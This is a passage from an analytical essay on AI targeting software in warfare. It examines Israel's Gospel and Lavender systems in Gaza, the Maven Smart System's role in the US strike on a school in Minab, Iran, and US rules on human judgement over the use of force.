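Matching has another drawback if the software advises a person who makes the final decision. Software tuned to a commander's priorities will tend to agree with the commander even when those priorities are the problem, so its agreement is poor evidence that a plan is sound. McVay and colleagues list whether such software could help decision-makers understand the trade-offs between courses of action as a question for future research. For that purpose, a headquarters might learn more by running several profiles on the same plans.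 If a cautious profile and a bold one rank the same plan first, the staff can spend their time checking the facts. If the profiles disagree, the commander can see which value the choice depends on.

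## Israel's target-recommendation systems in Gaza

Gaza provides some of the most detailed public evidence of what can happen when armies turn value judgements into numbers. After Hamas-led gunmen killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used software to help find targets for a very heavy bombing campaign. Soldiers, journalists and the IDF disagree about how carefully people checked the software's proposals. The argument has centred on the last seconds or minutes before approval, but people had already made several important choices before any name or building reached a reviewer.

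### Sites and people

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other sites as targets. According to a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, it uses hundreds of predictive algorithms to search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks for signs of things such as tunnels and rockets. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried rockets. An analyst vets each recommendation. If it passes, a senior officer adds it to a target bank.

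Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the IDF, said that analysts used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a target-recommendation system produced 100 a day. Great Reporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) notes that he was describing an operation in May 2021 and that his figures count proposed targets rather than strikes.

According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the news site Local Call, the Lavender system gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learns from data on known members and scores other people by how closely they resemble those members. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant can raise a score, as can changing phones or addresses often. Officers choose a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a possible target.

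In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), an interview with a lawyer and a computer scientist, Rehak identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning. Such a program trains on confirmed members and a large population whose status is unconfirmed. Without confirmed civilians for comparison, it is hard to measure how often the program mistakes a civilian for a militant. In a war, many civilians also change phones and addresses.

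The two systems could lead to the same kind of strike. +972's sources said that another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a person on the list entered their family home, and that the air force then bombed the house.

### What six officers said

+972 relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. They said intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand about two weeks into the war and found that 90% had a link to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. Four of the officers said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people.

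One of the six, a senior officer whom +972 calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each name. He checked only that the target was a man, because the army assumed that the armed groups had no women. He said he had "zero added value as a human". Two officers said that in the first weeks the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

The dates the officers gave are hard to reconcile. One said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two, which would put most of it before the army approved the wide use of Lavender's lists. Units may have worked differently, or officers may have misremembered a chaotic month.

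The 10% error rate is also uncertain. If 270 of 300 sampled names were right, sampling error alone would allow a true accuracy of about 86% to 93%. The definition of a right answer matters more. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. Checkers who shared that definition would have counted some civilians as correct results. Great Reporter notes that nobody has independently audited the error rate.

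Later accounts have applied the 10% error rate beyond the sample it came from. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a hostile report by Turkey's state broadcaster on more recent work by +972, puts the number of people wrongly marked at about 3,700, which is 10% of 37,000. But B. said that 37,000 was the peak and that the total depended on the threshold officers set, so the sample may have come from a shorter and more accurate list.

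### The denial and the later reporting

The IDF rejected much of this in a statement The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denies that the database lists people eligible for attack. The IDF says analysts must verify each target independently, and that it assesses the expected civilian harm separately for each target.

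Much of the IDF's statement sets out what its directives require, and officers could have departed from those directives under pressure. The IDF's denial that it uses AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with other evidence. Three people told the Washington Post that Lavender scored how likely people were to belong to a militant group. +972 obtained a 2023 lecture in which an IDF commander explained that his team ranked its results and set a threshold. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the IDF had earlier acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", though that may have referred to Gospel.

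The Post interviewed more than a dozen people and gave a less uniform account than +972. Vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, and the army cut this to one when the war began. In some cases, poorly trained soldiers attacked people without confirming the prediction. One person said that at times analysts only had to confirm that the target was male.

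In a footnote that cites only the Post's report, Kahn and colleagues conclude that the early account of decisions made within seconds was "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. The three-minute minimum reported by the Post is evidence against treating 20 seconds as normal practice. But the Post also reported checks that confirmed only that the target was male, which supports a central part of B.'s story, so Kahn and colleagues are more confident than their source allows. B. may have accurately described how he handled junior targets, and his colleagues may have spent hours on others.

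Other reports have also repeated the 20-second figure. A later article in +972 Magazine attributes it to "intelligence officers" in the plural, and TRT Haber presents it as the average. Keating still cited the "rubber stamp" account in October 2026.

The evidence for preset limits on civilian deaths is stronger. In December 2024 the New York Times published an investigation based on interviews with over 100 soldiers and officials. According to Firstpost, it found that the army had let mid-ranking officers order strikes that might kill up to 20 civilians, and the military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October. The newspaper also used data from Airwars, a London-based monitor. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* counts 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, though these strikes did not necessarily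 involve either system.

| Claim | +972's sourcing | Later reporting | The IDF's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender scores people | Officers and a 2023 lecture | Three people told the Post the same | A database that makes no such predictions |
| Checks took about 20 seconds | One officer's figure | Three minutes to five hours, at times only a check for sex | Analysts verify every target independently |
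| About 10% of names were wrong | Officers describing an internal sample | No independent audit | Not a list of people eligible for attack |
| 15 or 20 civilian deaths allowed per junior militant | Two officers | Up to 20, according to the New York Times | Each strike assessed individually, though the rules changed |

Reporting from 2025 and 2026 added detail but did not settle the dispute. An Associated Press investigation in Fortune (2025), based partly on internal documents, found that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology rose steeply after the Hamas attack, and that faulty data or flawed algorithms could lead to wrong targets. In September 2026 the Venice film festival gave a prize to *Naza*, a documentary in which soldiers describe the army's methods. One of its directors, Yuval Abraham, wrote the original +972 articles, so the film may not be a fully independent check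 on them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, argued in 2024 that nobody could fully test the claims unless the IDF gave access to its systems, which still appears to be true.

### Judgements made in advance

A score is a prediction, in Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, but somebody has to judge how high a person's score must be before the army may kill them. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers lowered the threshold for attacking, and that superiors shouted at them to find more targets.

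In a hypothetical case, a threshold of 90 produces a list of 1,000 names, of which 100 are wrong. Lowering the threshold to 80 adds another 1,000 people. Because the evidence against them is weaker, more of them would be civilians, perhaps 300. The list would then have 2,000 names, and the number of errors would have quadrupled to 400.

| Threshold | Names | Wrong names | Share wrong | Wrong names that are men | Most civilian deaths permitted, at 20 per name |
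|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 80 | 20,000 |
| 80 | 2,000 | 400 | 20% | 320 | 40,000 |

If a fifth of the wrong names belong to women, as assumed in the table, a reviewer who checks only for sex will catch those and pass the rest. When the threshold falls, the reviewer makes the same check, but four times as many men who should not be on the list get through. That increase results from an officer's decision to lower the threshold, probably made without seeing any of the men's names.

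The last column is a ceiling, not a forecast, calculated by multiplying the number of names by the number of deaths allowed for each. At 5 deaths per name, the ceiling for the shorter list would be 5,000. Lengthening the list and raising the limit to 20 would together increase the ceiling eightfold, though each change might seem moderate by itself. A cap on total deaths would prevent this increase. Dawn, citing Reuters' summary of the New York Times investigation, reports that the army had limited how many civilians its strikes could put at risk each day, and that it removed the limit.

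Data cannot show that 20 is the right limit on civilian deaths, because the limit depends on how many deaths the army is willing to accept. A US general told a defence magazine in 2021 that in the campaign against Islamic State the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero, and that for Osama bin Laden it would have been 30. B. recalled that during the Gaza war the limit fell from 15 to 5 after a week and later rose again.

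The Post describes another rule of this kind. One unit had to estimate how many civilians remained around some 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts divided the number of phones connecting to a nearby mast by the number of people thought to live in the district. If the result was 25% or less, the software showed a green light and the case could go to a commander. For example, the light would be green if 500 phones connected in a district of 2,000 people. But if there were two people for every connected phone, because children have no phones and batteries run out, half the residents would still be there. An analyst could do the division correctly and still miss this, or miss a full house in a nearly empty district.

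Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* gives some support to this account. In May 2024, the organisation found material that the Israeli military had apparently posted online by mistake, including what looked like operational data for projecting civilian harm in particular areas.

B. defended the statistical approach, saying he trusted it more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", since everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October. This is Santoro's objection to judgement under stress, and it is a strong one, because a grieving reviewer with wide discretion might approve more strikes than the software would. But the same people set the software's threshold, and its lack of emotion doesn't protect anyone if they lower that threshold because superiors are shouting. The people making these decisions were not always senior commanders. One of +972's sources said he had added about 1,200 people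 to the tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had dropped.

### What does not depend on the 20 seconds

The checks were probably short mainly because the rules required so little, rather than for lack of time. B. said that he did dozens a day, and even 90 checks of 20 seconds take only half an hour. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If each had worked eight hours a day on nothing else, they could have spent an hour on each of 37,000 names in just over two weeks, although in practice they had other work and not all of them were analysts. This supports Kahn and colleagues' focus on what commanders accepted, even if B.'s figure is accurate.

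The IDF and its critics agree that software helped to produce targets quickly, that a person approved them, and that the rules of engagement changed after 7 October. These points show that human approval of every target is not enough to establish how much protection civilians had, because a careful analyst could approve a strike under a limit of 20 civilian deaths that they would have to reject under a limit of zero.

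Other conclusions depend on the disputed facts. If the IDF's description of Lavender is right, no one was put on a target list because of a score, so the criticism of the threshold fails, though the criticism of the civilian limits remains. If reviewers commonly checked only that a target was male, they had no real power to override the software on who was a militant, and more time would have changed little unless they also had to look at the evidence. If most reviews took an hour or more, wrong names got through mainly because commanders accepted weak confirmation. None of these accounts is enough to work out how many people died because of Lavender's mistakes.

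The share of names that analysts rejected, and their reasons, would help to decide between these versions, but neither appears to be public. The army's records may not reveal the mistakes. According to TRT Haber, +972 found that the army recorded as a "terrorist" everyone it killed after the software had marked them, and that by August 2026 investigators had examined only about 150 cases out of tens of thousands of strikes. If the first claim is true, a check of Lavender against those records would count its errors as correct identifications.

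## The Maven Smart System and the strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military's target database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and planners had used the Maven Smart System to prepare the day's targets. As with Lavender, people disagreed about whether to blame the software or its users. The dispute over Lavender is largely about how closely reviewers looked at each name, but at Minab even a careful reviewer who relied on the database could have approved the strike.

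### How a target passes through Maven

Palantir, an American data analytics company, built Maven under a Pentagon contract. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) puts the contract's value at $1.3 billion. The system shows satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that also ran in the Los Angeles Times, counts more than 150 data inputs.

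When the target is a building, the process starts with a database entry where an intelligence agency has recorded what the site is. Planners load possible targets into Maven and use it to rank them by how well they serve the operation's aims. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article for the news site Semafor, writes that Maven can also suggest targets and help staff work out the munitions and fuel for a strike. Imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then review the list before the order reaches a launch crew.

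Accounts differ on what the language model inside Maven did. Military Times writes that Claude, Anthropic's model, helped rank targets and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Albergotti describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents. If Claude did draft justifications, they could have made a bad target look more thoroughly checked than it was, because a legal argument based on a wrong database entry can still be well written.

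Maven can also recognise objects in images, with an accuracy of roughly 60% according to Military Times. That ability probably mattered little at Minab. Albergotti reports that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the compound would have been a "deliberate target", which planners choose in advance from a list the military has compiled over decades.

Maven's main attraction is speed. Staff used to need hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, according to people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

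*Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, had a targeting cell of about 20 people that was roughly as efficient as the cell of more than 2,000 that US forces ran during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison is between exercises and a real campaign, so the two cells did not work on the same problem. It also concerns how much work a cell gets through, and a cell of 20 might process as many targets as one of 2,000 but have fewer people who would notice that a record was out of date.

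### A naval compound becomes a school

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and a Revolutionary Guard naval base inside the same compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had a website and was active on social media, and reporters later found it in Iranian business listings.

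An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and logged them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the analyst's notes never reached the people choosing targets. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, people reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

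Part of the reason is the age of the database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Pentagon built in the 1980s and which still relies heavily on manual data entry. A more automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The problem also affected US operations in Syria in the mid-2010s, where some of the target data was 10 or 20 years old.

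In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an opening attack overwhelming enough to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Talks with Iran had collapsed shortly before, leaving only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, according to The New Indian Express. Analysts could not update every record in time. According to a CNN report summarised in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), they updated records of mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed sites until later.

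The Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high-priority target for US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East. Planners entered the Minab site into Maven under its old classification, and the system listed it as a recommended target for the first day. Centcom officers created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform Accountability* (2026). Two sources told Reuters (2026) much the same in March. US forces hit over 1,000 targets, including the school, in the first 24 hours.

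The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery behind the target was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The fence, the separate entrance and the playground were all there by then. If the date is right, someone looking for signs of a school might have found them in the old picture, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of this story. Perhaps nobody was looking, because the label on the record already described the building.

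### Differing counts of the dead

The most detailed count comes from Minab's general prosecutor, who announced a final toll of 156 in early April, according to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026). The toll consists of 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Other counts are higher. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, written for CNN, cites one by Iranian state media. Michigan Public (2026), an American public radio station, reported at least 165 in March, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives a United Nations mission's count.

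| Who gave the figure | Total killed | Children | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's UN ambassador in Geneva, March | Not given | 150 students | Reuters |
| Public radio report, March | At least 165 | "Many" | Michigan Public |
| Iranian authorities, March | At least 175 | Not given | Human Rights Watch |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 | DeCamp |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 | Cohen |
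| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | Not given | EconoTimes |
| Bloomberg, September | More than 150 | At least 123 | Los Angeles Times |

The lower figures are probably closer to the truth. The prosecutor had five weeks to identify victims, and an Iranian official had no obvious reason to understate the number. Amnesty International also arrived at 156, including 120 children, though it may have relied on some of the same records. Military Times reported 168 total deaths in March. State media gave the same number for children alone, so someone may have mistaken an early total for a count of children.

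### An inquiry that the Pentagon has not published

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Within a week, analysts had finished the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, which establish basic facts such as whether a missile hit its intended target. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March and gave it to a general from outside Centcom, who submitted findings to Centcom in April.

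Cohen's sources say that by early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all the imagery and other intelligence. A US official told him that the formal investigation replaced it, because investigators should have no ties to agencies involved in the strike. That is a fair reason to stop the agency from judging its own data, though one of Cohen's sources thought both reviews could have happened. The need for independence doesn't explain why Centcom let only a handful of officers see the interviews with those involved. Commanders who were still bombing Iran could have used the interviews to avoid repeating the mistake.

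Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, planned to withhold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon could delay this for as long as it describes the inquiry as unfinished. The report was still unpublished on 23 October and appears to have been unpublished in early December.

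President Trump has said that he doesn't think anybody will ever be able to say what happened. The UN fact-finding mission, however, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports, and concluded that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

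Explanations of the strike therefore rest on what anonymous officials have said about parts of the inquiry or the planning, mostly to Bloomberg and CNN. Officials from one part of the military may prefer to blame another part.

### Old records, bypassed warnings and trust in Maven

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame human analysts for either missing changes in satellite images or noticing them and failing to correct the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since it can take in far more information and a simple internet search would have turned up the school.

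The first part of this has held up well. It fits Bloomberg's later account of the 2019 note, and an earlier case shows that a wrong record can mislead a staff that works entirely by hand. In 1999, before Maven, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because military databases did not contain the embassy's new address.

The AI that Centcom used processed the site and recommended it. Software that searches public maps and websites might well have found the school, but there is no evidence that anyone had set up Maven to do that. When Albergotti wrote in March that the suspicion of AI had "turned out to be wrong", the investigators had not yet finished, so it was too early to say.

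CNN's sources blame commanders more than analysts. They told the network in July that the Pentagon's systems carried warnings that records needed checking, and that senior commanders approved targets anyway. Two of them attributed the decision to "expediency" and said it contributed directly to the strike on the school. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that the old intelligence came from MIDB and its intended replacement, MARS.

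If CNN's sources are right, somebody in authority knew that the records might be bad, so the mistake was not simply an innocent reliance on a bad record. The summaries of CNN's report do not make clear how specific the warnings were. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. If a large share of the targets carried the same warning, it would have helped little in deciding which to check first, and a commander could easily have come to treat it as routine.

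Analysts checked mobile targets first, an order that also deserves some criticism. If they had ranked their checks by the harm a mistake could do, they would have looked at fixed sites in towns much earlier. A missile aimed at a launcher's old position often lands on empty ground, but one aimed at a building whose description is out of date may hit whoever uses the building now. Starting with mobile targets makes sense if the aim is to hit as many real targets as possible, because a launcher may have moved since yesterday and a building has not.

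The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described a series of smaller failures, including the outdated intelligence, the haste, and too much reliance on Maven by some people at Centcom. Some of these people expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials did not know why.

That expectation could do a lot of damage. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed targets have wrong records, and that planners believe Maven would flag 9 of them. If they see no flags, they will expect about one mistake at most. But if Maven does not check for old records, all 10 are still on the list. Kahn and colleagues would class the planners' failure to catch them as an error of omission.

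CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts seem to conflict, because in one the system gave warnings and in the other people waited for warnings that never came. But the accounts may concern different software and different people. The databases could have marked a record as old without Maven showing the mark to planners. Senior commanders might then have known of the warnings and set them aside, while planners saw a list without warnings and assumed that someone or something had checked it. The inquiry, if it is ever published, should be able to settle this.

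A Palantir spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts confirmed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They also said that users of tools such as Maven often come to understand them differently from what the contract says.

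The denial is reasonable but incomplete. Nothing published so far indicates that Maven malfunctioned, and the outdated entry came from the government. But a program can work as its contract specifies and still mislead people about what it checks. Palantir employs former senior officers at Centcom's headquarters in Tampa to keep the software running. There is no public information on whether any of them knew of the false expectation or tried to correct it.

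The strike probably would not have happened without the outdated record, since a correct one would have taken the school off the target list. The other failures explain why nobody caught the error. Maven's contribution is harder to judge. The administration chose the pace of the attack, but software that turns hours of work into minutes made that pace easier to attempt. In a slower campaign, commanders might have discovered that one record was badly out of date and suspended strikes on similar sites, but on 28 February they were in the middle of hitting over 1,000 targets.

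### Cuts to the civilian-harm staff

In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians because of a mistaken identification. The Biden administration then hired specialists in preventing such deaths. About 200 people eventually did this work, according to ProPublica reporting summarised by Straight Arrow News. They map where civilians live and work, estimate how many may be near a target, and suggest less dangerous ways to strike it.

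Hegseth cut these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team went from ten people to one, though Centcom later refilled a few posts. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Officials involved in the inquiry attributed this to the lack of staff and a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations. The military did not require such reviews, but they had become routine in recent years.

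Bloomberg's article calls it unclear whether a full team would have saved the school, but there is good reason to think it might have. Most people in the targeting process had to decide whether the site was what the database said it was, while civilian-harm specialists ask what else is nearby. The school stood less than 100 yards from a real naval base, so a specialist who fully believed the database could still have found the school while mapping the neighbourhood, then noticed that its location was the target.

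On the other hand, ten people would have had a few days to check more than 1,000 targets, and may have given most of their attention to sites in big cities. Restoring the posts would have changed nothing if commanders had still kept the team out of the planning. The cuts removed a check that had a fair chance of working, but nobody can quantify that chance.

Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth that connects the cuts to the school strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, has told Congress that the command is working to improve its protection of civilians. Centcom held a symposium on the subject in October. Specialists brought in after a war has begun can still help with later targets. The Straits Times reports other incidents with civilian casualties in the months after Minab.

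### Where a person could have stopped the strike

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether a human had verified the accuracy of the target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but a person can approve a target without verifying it, so his statement does not answer the Democrats' question.

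The published accounts describe several points at which someone could have removed the school from the list or delayed the strike.

| Point in the process | What reportedly happened | What the person would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst, 2019 | Logged the changes in a separate tool | A way to change the target database, or to alert whoever could |
| Later reviews of the database entry | Nobody updated it | The 2019 note, or a reason to look for signs of civilian use |
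| Planners using Maven, February 2026 | Some expected it to flag old records | A clear statement of what Maven did not check |
| Civilian-harm team | Did not review the site | A place in the planning, and a local map |
| Vetting of the intelligence | Optional, and unclear whether it took place | An order to do it, and sources other than the database |
| Human check 24 to 48 hours before the strike | Unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison of images | A recent image next to an old one |
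| Commander's approval | Went ahead despite warnings, according to CNN's sources | The age of the record, and permission to postpone |

The vetting in the fifth row is a separate check on whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could hardly find people to do it. A headquarters could therefore have ordered every check and still lacked enough people who knew how to do them well.

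Adding reviewers helps only if they have different evidence. Suppose five people review a target, and each has a one-in-two chance of noticing that a record is wrong. If they consult different sources and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five miss the error is about 3%. If all five read only the same database entry, they will all see the building listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the chance that they all miss the error is close to 100%. The lawyer's approval may then reassure the commander, even though the lawyer knew no more about the building than the commander did.

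Confidence in the military classification seems to have stayed high as the site moved from one stage to the next, according to The New Indian Express. Focus.ua's *Провал розвідки і технологій* carries remarks, in Ukrainian, from an official who took part in the inquiry. The official recalled that they had been confident in their intelligence and concluded that one should never be too confident.

A commander who knew that the record was ten years old and that nobody had checked it recently would have had enough reason to move the site to a later day, even without knowing that the building was a school. A delay would have been risky, since the plan depended on surprise and the Revolutionary Guard's navy could threaten ships in the Strait of Hormuz. But planners could have kept the base on the first day's list and postponed the buildings whose use they had not confirmed. The commander would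 have needed to see each record's age, because a general warning about old data gives no reason to delay one building more than another.

One of CNN's sources said that Pentagon officials knew within days how the mistake had happened, which suggests that the evidence was not hard to find. The search was easier after the strike, because staff had one site to examine instead of more than 1,000 entries, and news reports had already identified it as a school. Even so, looking up each fixed target on a public map is a simple task.

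### Automated checks added since the strike

Palantir has since added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work said these functions look for facts that would disqualify a target, flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, and have already caught some anomalies. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts also want software to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps and pass anything odd to a person.

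The obvious objection to the remedy is that it relies further on Maven when people already trusted the software too much. In February, some planners wrongly believed that Maven checked for old records. It apparently does now, so planners have better reason to believe this and less reason to check for old records themselves.

Whether that matters depends on how well the new checks work. If careful staff caught half of the 10 wrong targets in the earlier example of 1,000, five would remain.

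| Who checks | Wrong targets left |
|---|---|
| Careful staff alone | 5 |
| Software that catches 8 of 10, plus careful staff | 1 |
| The same software, with staff who have stopped looking | 2 |
| Software that catches 1 of 10, with staff who have stopped looking | 9 |

The second row assumes that the staff are as likely to notice the mistakes the software misses as any others. If the software is good, the army is better off with it even if people become less careful. The last row is the dangerous case. It could arise if the software looks for contradictions only within the old database. At Minab, that database may have contained none. The evidence was in a separate tool, in newer images and on the internet, and neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has disclosed whether the new functions search all of these.

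A good check would also produce false alarms, and better software cannot prevent commanders from dismissing the correct warnings along with the false ones. If the check flags 300 targets on the eve of an attack and 292 turn out to be sound, commanders may also dismiss the warnings about the other eight, as CNN's sources say they did with the earlier warnings.

The case for automating some of this work is still strong. A program can compare every target with a map each night, just as thoroughly each time, and human reviewers had years to notice the school. Some of the necessary repairs don't require AI. An ordinary connection between the analyst's tool and the target database in 2019, seven years before the strike, might have saved the children.

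Planting errors in a practice target list, such as a clinic listed as a barracks, would show whether staff still look at unflagged targets.

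## Rules that require human judgement

Several of the checks that might have saved the school in Minab were optional. Governments' rules and statements about human control of military AI differ in whether they are binding, which systems they cover, and what they require of the person who decides.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American text is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. Its central rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve every attack, and it permits autonomous weapons if they pass a review.

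Three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before forces use it. They check, for instance, that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will stop or ask for instructions if it can't. The Department of Defense exempts some weapons from this review, such as supervised defences that shoot down incoming missiles to protect a base or a crewed ship. The deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

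Neither version defines "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing a chance to clarify the term, and the Arms Control Association pointed out the same omission. The vagueness was deliberate. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States argued that the appropriate level of judgement varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function within one weapon. It added that people can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand.

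On that view, a captain who switches on an automatic missile defence in an empty stretch of ocean may have exercised enough judgement for every shot it then fires, while one who does so beside a busy air corridor might not have. The distinction is sensible, but it leaves the Pentagon to decide in each case whether it has met its own standard.

Software that only makes recommendations falls under the directive if it is part of a weapon system. The Department of Defense excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", but includes semi-autonomous weapons, which may find, identify and prioritise targets as long as an operator selects the ones to attack. The directive covers a targeting aid built into a missile battery, but probably not a program that ranks targets in a headquarters, as Maven does. A lawyer could argue otherwise, because the Pentagon's dictionary counts equipment related to a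 weapon as part of the weapon system.

Even if that argument succeeded, Maven would be exempt from the senior review as a semi-autonomous weapon. More usefully, the directive's requirements on design and training would apply. The screen would have to be easy for trained operators to understand, and the armed services would have to make sure that operators and commanders knew the system's limitations. Such training might have corrected some Centcom planners' belief that Maven flagged old records.

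### An overdue revision and an unpublished doctrine

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required a review every year after that. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the memorandum could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. The firm dates it to 5 June, which makes the deadline 3 September. No revised directive appears to have been released, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

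A less visible change, to the doctrine on how US forces choose targets, may matter more for decision support. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes the new version, which the military approved in April 2026 but did not release. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action, and envisions future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. It also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing.

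The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This description of current practice is compatible with the doctrine, because the doctrine's passage on AI initiating actions is about the future. Letting AI initiate actions would move people from in the loop to on the loop, meaning a strike would go ahead unless someone stopped it.

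### The laws of war apply whatever the tool

An officer who approves a strike has the same legal duties whether a program, a junior analyst or an informer suggested the target. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) lists the main ones: to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid disproportionate civilian harm and to take feasible precautions.

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions states these duties most fully. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its basic rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Under Article 57, those who "plan or decide upon" an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm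 would be excessive. Many states take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances at the time.

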